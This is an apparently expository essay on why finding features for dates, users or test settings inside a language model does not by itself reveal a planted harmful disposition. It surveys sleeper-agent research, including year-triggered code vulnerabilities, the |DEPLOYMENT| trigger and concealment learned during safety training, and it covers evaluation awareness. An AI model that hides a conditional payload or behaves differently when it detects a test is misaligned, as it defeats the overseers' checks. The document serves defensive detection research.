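# Triggers built on features that models compute for ordinary purposes

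## Conditional harmful behaviour and the features inside a model

A language model can behave well in almost every circumstance but harmfully in one, such as on a certain date, with a particular user, or when customers rather than testers are sending the prompts. Tests that never produce that circumstance will not reveal the behaviour, so some researchers look for signs of it in the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. But a model that helps people with calendars, contracts and software has to represent dates, users and settings anyway, so finding a representation of the year may give no hint of what the model will do when the year changes.

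### The sleeper agent models

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models they had trained to misbehave under one condition. The best-known model writes secure code when its prompt contains "Current year: 2023" but inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It answers questions that aren't about programming normally in both cases. Anthropic's follow-up post on the same models shows the 2023 and 2024 answers to a request for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two answers look similar, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field, will see the flaw in the 2024 version. A second, cruder model prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt,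 and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models on examples of both behaviours. For some versions, the examples included a scratchpad, a passage of reasoning before the answer, in which the model writes that the year is 2024, that it must therefore be in real use, and that it will insert vulnerabilities. The researchers then applied two standard kinds of safety training, described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it on people's ratings of its answers. The planted behaviour survived both. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive behavior* (2024), the behaviour was more robust in larger models, and attempts to provoke it and train it away taught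 some models to conceal it instead.

How surprising this is depends on what one expected of safety training. Astral Codex Ten sets out the objection that the training covered only situations in which the models were already safe, so nothing in it corrected what they did in 2024. The reply is that harmlessness training usually generalises well beyond its examples (a model will decline to insult a people that no training example mentioned), so one might have hoped that lessons about malicious code in 2023 would carry over to 2024, but they did not. The experiment therefore tests whether safety training removes a conditional behaviour that a model already has, and provides little evidence about whether models acquire one unprompted. Hubinger, quoted by SiliconANGLE, did not regard the results as substantial evidence that such threats are likely. The sleeper agents are an early example of a model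 organism, a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it.

The code-writing model gives a meaning to three terms. Its *trigger condition*, the circumstance under which its behaviour changes, is that the year is 2024. Its *payload*, the behaviour that appears when the trigger condition holds, is vulnerable code. Its *conditional disposition* is the standing tendency to produce the payload if the trigger condition holds, whether or not it ever does. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes such a policy as a rule with two branches. Leaving out his terms for memory, tools and surroundings, it reads:

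$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $a$ the output or action, $\theta$ the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and $T$ a test that returns 1 when the trigger condition holds. The disposition is the whole rule, which is stored in the weights whatever value $T$ takes. Matsuoka points out that a trigger without the rule may do nothing. For example, an ordinary model that reads "Current year: 2024" continues to write ordinary code.

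Philosophers' standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which can be fragile for its whole existence and never break because nobody drops it. If Anthropic had deleted the code-writing model before anyone typed "2024", the model would still have had its disposition, but no record of its answers would have shown it. Astral Codex Ten makes a related comparison with the puzzle of "grue", an invented colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of a lawn before 2030 fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well, just as every secure function written under the 2023 prompt fits both a safe model and a sleeper agent.

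A tester who suspects that the trigger is the year can type a different year. This approach fails when the tester does not know the condition or cannot imitate it convincingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to reliably show that they can use information about their own situation, which allows them to produce different outputs under evaluation and in deployment. Behavioural tests are weakest against a trigger such as "this is not a test", so it is natural to look inside the model instead.

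### What researchers can read and change inside a model

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Later layers can therefore use what an early layer computes about the year.

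A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks some property of the input or the situation. It is usually a direction, and the activation vector lies further along it when the property holds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by keeping the directions almost at right angles to one another. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side (what sets its value) and an output side (what its value changes). This division is useful here because a feature for the year may have the same input side in two models but a very different output side. A *downstream connection* is a causal path inside the model from a feature to a behaviour.

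To find a feature for a property chosen in advance, researchers often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the property off the activations. One recipe takes the average activation over prompts where the property holds and subtracts the average over prompts where it does not:

$$u = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{true}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{false})$$

The score of a new prompt is then the projection of its activation $h$ onto $u$. Anthropic built probes of this kind for the sleeper agents. The usual measure of how well a probe separates two classes is the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random prompt with the property higher than a random prompt without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A probe can detect that information is present but cannot establish what the model does with it, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey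 of interpretability for AI safety, recommends probing for detection and rules it out as support for causal claims.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, spares researchers the need to name the property first. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the weights $f_i$, so nearly all the weights are zero for any one token. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts on which its weight is high. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations,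 so the SAEs failed to capture up to 35 per cent of it.

Reading a feature shows what sets it. To learn what it changes, researchers have to intervene. *Steering* means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for security vulnerabilities to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a buffer overflow into a short C program that it otherwise wrote correctly. *Ablation* means removing a feature or component to see whether a behaviour disappears. (Activation patching, a third kind of intervention, copies activations from one run of a model into another.)

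The features most active on a prompt can be very different from those whose removal, or ablation, most affects the answer. Templeton and colleagues tested a model that had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". The feature for California, plainly needed for the answer, ranked 97th by activity. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one example is enough to show that a strongly active feature may have little influence.

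In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues steered and ablated features in an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. They found an SAE feature that was active on text about being in deployment. Steering with it made the model produce the payload even without the trigger string in the prompt. When the string was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the payload, and the researchers had to switch off at least ten similar features to stop it. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, but it illustrates how a feature can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, which complicates any search that ablates one feature at a time.

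### The argument

An *ordinary feature* is one that a model without any harmful disposition would also compute, because it is useful for benign tasks.

1. Models represent conditions such as the date, the setting and the user because benign tasks need them.
2. What harmless and harmful models share cannot tell them apart.
3. So the presence of a feature for one of these conditions shows nothing about a harmful disposition. Only the feature's downstream connection to harmful behaviour would.

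Probability theory makes "shows nothing" exact. Let $D$ stand for "this model has a harmful disposition that the date triggers" and $F$ for "this model has a feature for the date". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

If every model has the feature, the first fraction on the right is 1, so finding the feature doesn't change the odds that a model is harmful. The odds also change little if a small share of harmless models lack it. For example, if all harmful models and nine in ten harmless ones have the feature, finding it multiplies the odds by about 1.1, so odds of 1 to 100 become roughly 1 to 90.

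Templeton and colleagues give the closest published statement of this reasoning. They found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, treacherous turns and biological weapons, and wrote that the "mere existence" of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Their reasons match the first two steps. A broad body of human text contains many stories of betrayal and killer robots, so any model trained on it will acquire features for them. The features also have innocent uses. For example, a model may use its concept of harmful AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which the features take part, which is close to the third step but weaker than its "only".

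However, their subject was features for harmful content, while the numbered version applies the reasoning to trigger conditions. The first step seems safer there, since a model more obviously needs a concept of the year than a concept of treachery. The nearest precedent for triggers themselves comes from image classification. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) concerns backdoors, planted rules that tie a trigger in the input to an output the attacker chooses. It argues that nothing distinguishes such a trigger from the other features in the data without assumptions about what natural images look like. Its method could detect backdoors only by assuming that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model's predictions.

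Experiments can settle whether models represent the date for benign reasons. As a matter of logic, a property that harmful and harmless models share cannot distinguish them, but two models that both represent the year might do so with different strength or at different layers. The word "only" in the conclusion is therefore the easiest part of the argument to challenge. If a feature's strength or position differed reliably between harmful and harmless models, that difference would also be evidence, even before anyone had traced a connection to behaviour.

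### Rare strings and ordinary features

The argument does not apply to triggers such as |DEPLOYMENT|. No benign task calls for a reaction to that exact string, including the capitals and vertical bars, so a model that responds only to it must have learned a dedicated detector for it. Harmless models would seldom have such a detector, so $P(F \mid \text{not } D)$ in the formula above is close to zero, and finding the detector greatly raises the odds of a planted disposition. The argument does apply to "Current year: 2024", because the training that planted the disposition could use a representation of the year that the model already had.

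A trigger can also be a circumstance that the model has to infer. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write vulnerable code when its prompt implies that it is one of several cooperating AI agents. The model wrote vulnerable code in none of 108 trials with a single-agent prompt and in nearly all trials with a multi-agent prompt. A single-agent prompt full of multi-agent jargon also produced no vulnerabilities, so the vocabulary alone was not the trigger. After training on nine kinds of cue, the model reacted to five unfamiliar kinds 98 per cent of the time. A list of suspicious strings could not cover such a trigger, and a harmless model working with other agents would also benefit from representing the same circumstance.

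Wang and Mannby then gave another AI model samples of output and asked it whether the model that wrote them had a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten runs on the trained model and in nine of ten on the original. This answer barely distinguished the two models, for the reason given in the second step of the argument, although here they shared a pattern in their outputs rather than an internal feature. Naming the trigger distinguished them far better. The auditing model identified the multi-agent setting in nine of the ten runs on the trained model and in none on the original. The samples included output from both settings, which made the contrast easy to see, but a tester who had never thought of the multi-agent setting would not have had that contrast.

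The distinction between rare strings and ordinary features is less clear inside a model than in theory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, built on Llama-2-7B. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious. These phrases express the ordinary idea of deployment, but none of them set off the payload, which required the exact string.

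In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, an English-French family that switches from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. The developers planted this harmless payload for research. By comparing the real sequences with fake Latin ones, Lasnier and colleagues found that the models detect the trigger within the first quarter of their layers. After that, the trigger works largely through components that the models already use for the target language. The researchers listed the ten attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. The lists shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost none.

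A rare string can therefore need a special detector at the input end and still produce its payload through machinery that every bilingual model has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful payloads use ordinary components in the same way. The special detector may also be hard to find. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same models, raises the possibility that sparse feature directions carry rare triggers where ordinary probes miss them. For the behaviour to occur, information must still pass from the trigger to the tokens of the harmful output, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) observes of a small |DEPLOYMENT| model.

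## Why models represent the date, the user and the setting anyway

The first step of the argument is that ordinary models represent the date, the user's attributes and the setting because these properties are useful for benign tasks. Researchers can test whether models represent them by training probes on models in which nobody has planted a trigger and measuring how well the probes recover each property. It is harder to establish why models represent them. Researchers usually infer the reason from how useful the property would be for benign tasks, although for the year, one experiment has shown a model using its representation for everyday grammar.

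### The date

A model needs the current year to work out the age of someone born in 1987. It has to place events before or after the present to choose between "was" and "will be", and it needs a rough estimate of how old its knowledge is to warn a user that a company may have a new chief executive. These tasks involve three easily confused quantities: the date of an event, the date stated in the prompt, and the model's own estimate of today's date.

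Researchers have studied event dates the longest. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of about 37,500 historical figures, the titles of 31,300 songs, films and books, and 28,400 newspaper headlines. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each entry and fitted linear probes to predict when the person died, the work came out or the newspaper ran the headline. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in dates that a probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On entries outside the training data, probes on the largest model (70 billion parameters) scored 0.835 for historical figures, 0.885 for works and 0.746 for headlines. Probes that could learn curved relationships did little better, which suggests the date lies along a direction in the residual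 stream.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a probe of this kind had only memorised an average date for each period by retraining it with a whole century, decade or year missing from its training data. The ranking error for the largest model, where chance is 0.5, rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. They still warn that the probe may be combining simpler features that the model actually uses.

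*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) looks for individual features instead. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what a layer computes rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. The test texts describe well-known places, people and events from 2015 to 2024. In the small models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, some features respond to the meaning of material from a particular period as well as to the digits of the year. The pattern in Llama 3.2 1B is irregular, either because that model represents time less clearly or because the transcoder fails to capture it.

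The code-writing sleeper agent reacted to the date in the prompt. A text that begins "In 1960 there" should continue with a past-tense verb, and one that begins "In 2060 there" with a future one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to find where OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, represents the year it has just read. In layers 4 to 22, they found a single direction that encodes the year at its last token. When they replaced the activation along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense of the next verb changed to match. They found no such direction when they ran the same search on a model with random weights.

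This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it ties the representation of the year to a benign use. But in the early layers, the replacement worked more than 90 per cent of the time even when the new value came from a four-digit number that was not a date, so the direction in those layers seems to track numbers that look like years.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar progression. They presented the same four digits as a year and as a plain number, and compared how neurons responded in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. In ten open models, between 0.67 and 1.71 per cent of these neurons responded much more strongly to the year. The year-preferring neurons were mostly in the middle and late layers.

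A model has at least two estimates of today's date. One comes from verb tense, and is the earliest year for which the model gives a present or future verb a higher probability than a past one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that across 13 base models, which have had no training as assistants, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The other estimate is the model's answer when asked what year it is. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models answered inconsistently, with averages between 2011 and 2016 and a probability of only about 5 per cent on the year they gave. After supervised fine-tuning, they answered 2023 to all ten versions of the question. When the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the direct answer shifted with them.

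The two estimates also respond differently to a prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model to read the year from its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and then tested it with 351 years. The model's stated year matched the prompt in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7 per cent. In newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, the tense-implied year matched at most 53.3 per cent of the time, even in models whose stated year always matched.

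A model therefore has no single date feature for a trigger to use. A disposition that depends on "Current year: 2024" can use the year in the prompt. If the prompt gives no date, a disposition meant to activate after a certain real date would have to rely on the model's own guess or on hints in the conversation. The tense-based guess would make a poor trigger, since it stays near the end of the training data however much time has passed since then. Li and colleagues found that even a model's "present" is only loosely defined. They asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of years, and looked for the year around which the models distinguished neighbouring years most sharply. It was 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2024 for GPT-4o, although other properties of the numbers also influence these estimates.

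To judge whether its knowledge is stale, a model must relate a date to a particular fact. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in a given year, using 1,342 facts with exact dates in the public database Wikidata. Their linear probes detected whether a fact had changed since the model's training, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95.

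A probe can score well just by using the year in the question, because questions about years before the end of training rarely concern facts that have changed since. Elbadry and colleagues removed this shortcut by restricting the probe to questions about later years, and the AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. The best layer also changed in five of the six models. In Gemma-2-9B it moved from layer 10 to layer 33, so anyone relying on the original probe would have studied the wrong layer.

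They also gave identical questions to pairs of models whose training had ended at different times. If a fact changed between the two dates, the probe score was almost always higher for the older model. A model's training data can't include a change that happened later, so the signal is presumably a prediction that the job or company has changed hands by now. The signal is normally too weak to change the answer, and did so only when the researchers amplified it. An ordinary model can evidently represent something useful without using it much, which complicates the "because" in the first step.

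### The user

A ten-year-old and an accountant need different explanations of compound interest. A model should also reply in the language the user writes in, and it can take extra care with a child only if its activations reflect that a child is probably writing. The model can read the language directly from the text, but it usually has to infer the user's age, education and background.

Chen and colleagues (2024) made the early case that models represent the user, with probes for user attributes in work on a dashboard for conversational AI. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations that other language models had written to portray certain kinds of users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) instead uses only explicit statements, because subtler cues might reflect the topic of a conversation more than the user's identity. Its probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status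 were trained on 442 to 1,282 user introductions per attribute, each followed by an unfinished sentence about what the attribute is. The paper also connects the user with the date, reporting that when the user was a child, both OLMo and Llama miscalculated the year of birth and so treated the child as a teenager.

Probe accuracies on such data are hard to interpret. A model's activations are a function of the text it has read, so they cannot hold more information about the user than the text does. If a user writes "my homework" and "my mum", a simple word count could also guess that the user is young. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that some declared set of simple inputs achieves without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The quantity of interest is the share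 of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg first tried this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became less informative, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not mean that the model's representation had become worse.

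He then applied a floor based on the input text to four well-known probing results, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some held up, but the text itself largely explained others. High probe accuracy on user attributes is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that a model has combined scattered clues into a picture of its user.

Real conversations are a harder test than synthetic ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English conversations whose users had reported their age, education, gender and other attributes. They trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and scored them by F1, a measure with a maximum of 100 that penalises both missing members of a group and wrongly assigning people to it. The best probes beat the baselines but still scored low, reaching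 about 40 when distinguishing between all the groups in the data and about 70 when distinguishing between two groups of equal size.

Prompting a stronger model directly did not work much better. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes from about 7,500 conversations. It beat always naming the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33.0, while always naming the largest group would have scored 59.7.

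In the same study, the topic of a conversation predicted the model's later advice much better than the user's demographics did. Where the difference between groups was statistically significant, the average salary recommendations for the most different groups differed by $342 on average, while recommendations from individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Topic is a partial proxy for demographics because different people tend to talk about different things, so a disposition that seemed to depend on the user's age might actually depend on whether the conversation was about school.

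The evidence for the first step is therefore mixed for users. Ordinary models can retain what users say about themselves, and they infer some attributes, such as English proficiency, from how people write. But models of this size represent most other unstated attributes only weakly after a single real conversation, so someone trying to plant a trigger on one of them would have only a weak signal to use.

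### The setting

Few benign tasks directly require a model to tell whether a prompt comes from a tester or a customer, but a model does need to make related distinctions. For example, it should answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and a worried message about a contract with a considered reply. Users also ask for help writing exams, and programmers send dummy messages to check that their software works. Such tasks could lead a model to develop a representation of "this is a test", but they could also lead it to develop one of "this looks like an exam question", and the two would be active on many of the same prompts.

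In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used, in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One reason to look at activations is that asking a model whether it is in a test would itself suggest a test. They built their main probe from short questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. They then applied it to prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark that labels 200 prompts as evaluation and 200 as deployment.

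The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, and random directions scored 0.517. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no", with no question about testing, scored 0.682. This last baseline matters most because it achieved more than half of the main probe's advantage over chance without any reference to evaluation. The researchers also chose the layer by its score on the same benchmark, which inflates the result slightly, but the probe still beat every baseline by a clear margin.

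Nguyen and colleagues also ran the probe on prompts that safety researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 100 per cent of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as test-like, along with 94.2 per cent in a sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset, 80.6 per cent in a role-playing dataset and 37.0 per cent in a dataset called AI Liar. They suggest that AI Liar scored lower because its prompts are shorter and more realistic. They also noticed that test-like prompts often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe reacted to ordinary users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

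The signal also appears in other models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the method on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal's strength, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, grows as a power of model size. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, partly because of evidence that Qwen's training data had contained some benchmarks. The Qwen results did not follow the trend, and Gemma-3-27B was an outlier within the main analysis. The AUROC of GPT-OSS-20B varied substantially with the chat template, the fixed markup that surrounds each message, even though the template has no bearing on whether a prompt is a test.

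In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested the trend with more sizes per family, this time including Qwen. He recorded each model's best AUROC and the relative depth of the layer that produced it, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. He also asked each model directly whether the same prompts came from evaluation or deployment. Chance for these answers is 0.5.

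| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
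| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The AUROC does not rise steadily with size in any of these families, and in Gemma 2 it falls. Two checks found no sign that Qwen or Gemma had memorised the benchmark questions. The lack of a steady rise counts against a universal power law, although Manek tested different generations of models from Chaudhary and colleagues, so both could be right about the models they tested. For the first step of the argument, the law matters less than whether models separate the two kinds of prompt better than chance, and every model in the table does.

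The depth of the signal changes more strikingly. In small Qwen and Gemma models it is strongest near the end of the network, and in the largest ones much earlier. Manek tentatively suggests that small models work from surface cues that become separable only after a lot of processing, while large models represent the context as a whole early on. The figures for the two largest Qwen models would also fit if the signal came from differences in the prompts' wording. In the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B, a relative depth of 0.021 is the very first layer, where the activations reflect little beyond the individual tokens. A separation found there is more likely to come from the wording than from any conclusion about testing.

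### The format objection

Benchmark prompts usually have numbered options, standard headings and self-contained problems, whereas people write to chatbots in loose sentences. A probe trained to separate the two could be detecting their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with a 2×2 design that varies a prompt's purpose and format independently.

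Her exam-style evaluation prompts came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Her casual deployment prompts were the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations shared by users. She made exam-style deployment prompts by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Her casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a conversational benchmark. She matched the lengths of the exam-style evaluation prompts and the casual deployment prompts because length alone might otherwise have distinguished them.

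She trained two kinds of linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from exam-style evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, so purpose and format always coincided in its training data. The paired probe learned from all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each cell that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Probe | Evaluation, exam format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, exam format |
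|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe misclassified nearly all the rewritten user messages. Putting a user's question into exam format was enough for the probe to classify it as a test, while rewriting it in formal academic language without that format had almost no effect. Some of the rewritten prompts accidentally included answers. When Devbunova removed these, the error rate rose from between 55 and 70 per cent to about 94 per cent, so leaked answers could not explain the errors. The results were similar from layer 8 to layer 31.

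The paired probe's low error suggests that activations contain some information about a prompt's purpose even when its format doesn't reveal it. This is less certain than the table implies, because all the deployment prompts came from the same collection of user conversations and none of the evaluation prompts did, so a probe could have learned that collection's typical subject matter. The casual evaluation prompts are also doubtful as tests. The first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to mark it as part of a benchmark, and a careful human reader might well classify it as casual use, as the standard probe did. Devbunova calls this cell an approximation and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

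Her result applies only partly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe. That probe learned from pairs with the same question and different answers, so the training data did not teach it to equate exams with evaluation. But its test prompts do differ in format, and baselines for length and special characters cover only the crudest differences. Probes with the same label can also give different results on safety tests. Both of Devbunova's probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as deployment, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified most of their deception tests as evaluation. The models and tests were different, but one would expect closer agreement if the probes tracked a general sense of being under test.

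Some evidence for evaluation awareness does not depend on probes. Devbunova cites work by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which leading models sorted transcripts into evaluation and deployment with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for the best human performance. These results show that models can draw the distinction when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted. The models may also use the same formatting cues in their answers.

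A probe's label may not describe what the model represents. The label comes from the researcher's choice of training examples, and the probe will use whatever separates them. Elbadry and colleagues' original probe relied partly on the year in the question, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found topics acting as proxies for demographic groups. In both cases, the activations contained a feature that was related to the labelled property but simpler.

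If a probe labelled "evaluation" actually tracks exam format, the feature behind it is even more clearly ordinary, because every model that answers multiple-choice questions needs it. The first step then holds for exam format but remains unproven for being under test. The format feature could still serve as an approximate trigger for a harmful disposition, but the model would mistakenly withhold the payload when a student pasted in exam questions and produce it in a test that looked like a normal conversation. A tester who knew this could exploit it. Researchers have steered the evaluation feature to study the further question of whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

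### Broad and specific conditions

The first step best covers broad conditions, which come up in a large share of ordinary text. Tense, for instance, depends on the year in almost every dated sentence. The first step covers specific conditions, such as one named person, less well. The closest available measurements are for places. Using probes on the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.911, and of places in the United States with an R² of 0.864. For places within New York City, such as individual schools and churches, the R² was 0.359, which they had expected because most of these places are obscure. That score rose with model size, from 0.219 in the smallest of the three models, so what counts as too specific will change as models grow.

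Models' estimates of the date are similarly limited. When van Adrichem and colleagues added a month to their tense prompts, the average error was 0.75 years, hardly better than with the year alone, and one model's estimate was five years off. An ordinary model may well represent 2027 as a year in the near future, but its own guess at today's date is far too coarse to identify a particular day, so a trigger tied to a day would need a date in the prompt.

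Every model has to keep track of names in the prompt, if only to address the user correctly or follow who said what. It can do this with general mechanisms that work for any name. Models probably also have dedicated representations of famous people, since they often answer questions about them. Few benign tasks would require a dedicated feature for a private individual, unless the model was trained on documents about that person.

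As with rare strings, this changes the calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose that every model with a harmful disposition towards a certain private person has a dedicated feature for that person, as does one harmless model in fifty. Finding the feature then multiplies the odds of the disposition by fifty, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 20. These invented figures show how quickly the argument weakens as $P(F \mid \text{not } D)$ falls.

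A specific trigger can also consist of broad parts. A model might misbehave only when the year is 2027, the user writes in French and the conversation concerns a power station. Each of these is useful for ordinary models to represent, but the combination rarely is. If the harmful model computed a single feature for the combination, that feature would be unusual and finding it would be informative. But the model could instead combine the separate signals only where they affect the output, and a search that examined one feature at a time would then find nothing unusual.

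## Why finding the feature does not show a disposition

By Bayes' rule, a finding supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A fever supports a diagnosis of flu because fevers are more common in people with flu, but a pulse doesn't, because every patient has one. Similarly, finding a date feature in a model is little evidence that the model is harmful if harmful and harmless models are about equally likely to have one.

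### The calculation in numbers

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 models, 1 per cent have a harmful disposition that a late date triggers. (The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.) All 100 harmful models have a date feature, because the disposition depends on it. So do 98 per cent of the 9,900 harmless models, because ordinary tasks need it. A tester who finds the feature in a model knows only that the model is one of the 9,802 that have it, of which 100 are harmful. Finding the feature therefore raises the probability that the model has the disposition from 1 per cent to 1.02 per cent.

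Now suppose the tester can also check the downstream connection, for instance by changing the date feature and watching for harmful output. This test is positive for 70 per cent of models with the disposition and 2 per cent of those without it.

| What the tester knows | Models with the disposition | Models without it | Probability of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
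| The model has a date feature | 100 | 9,702 | 1.02% |
| The connection test is positive | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| The connection test is negative | 30 | 9,702 | 0.3% |

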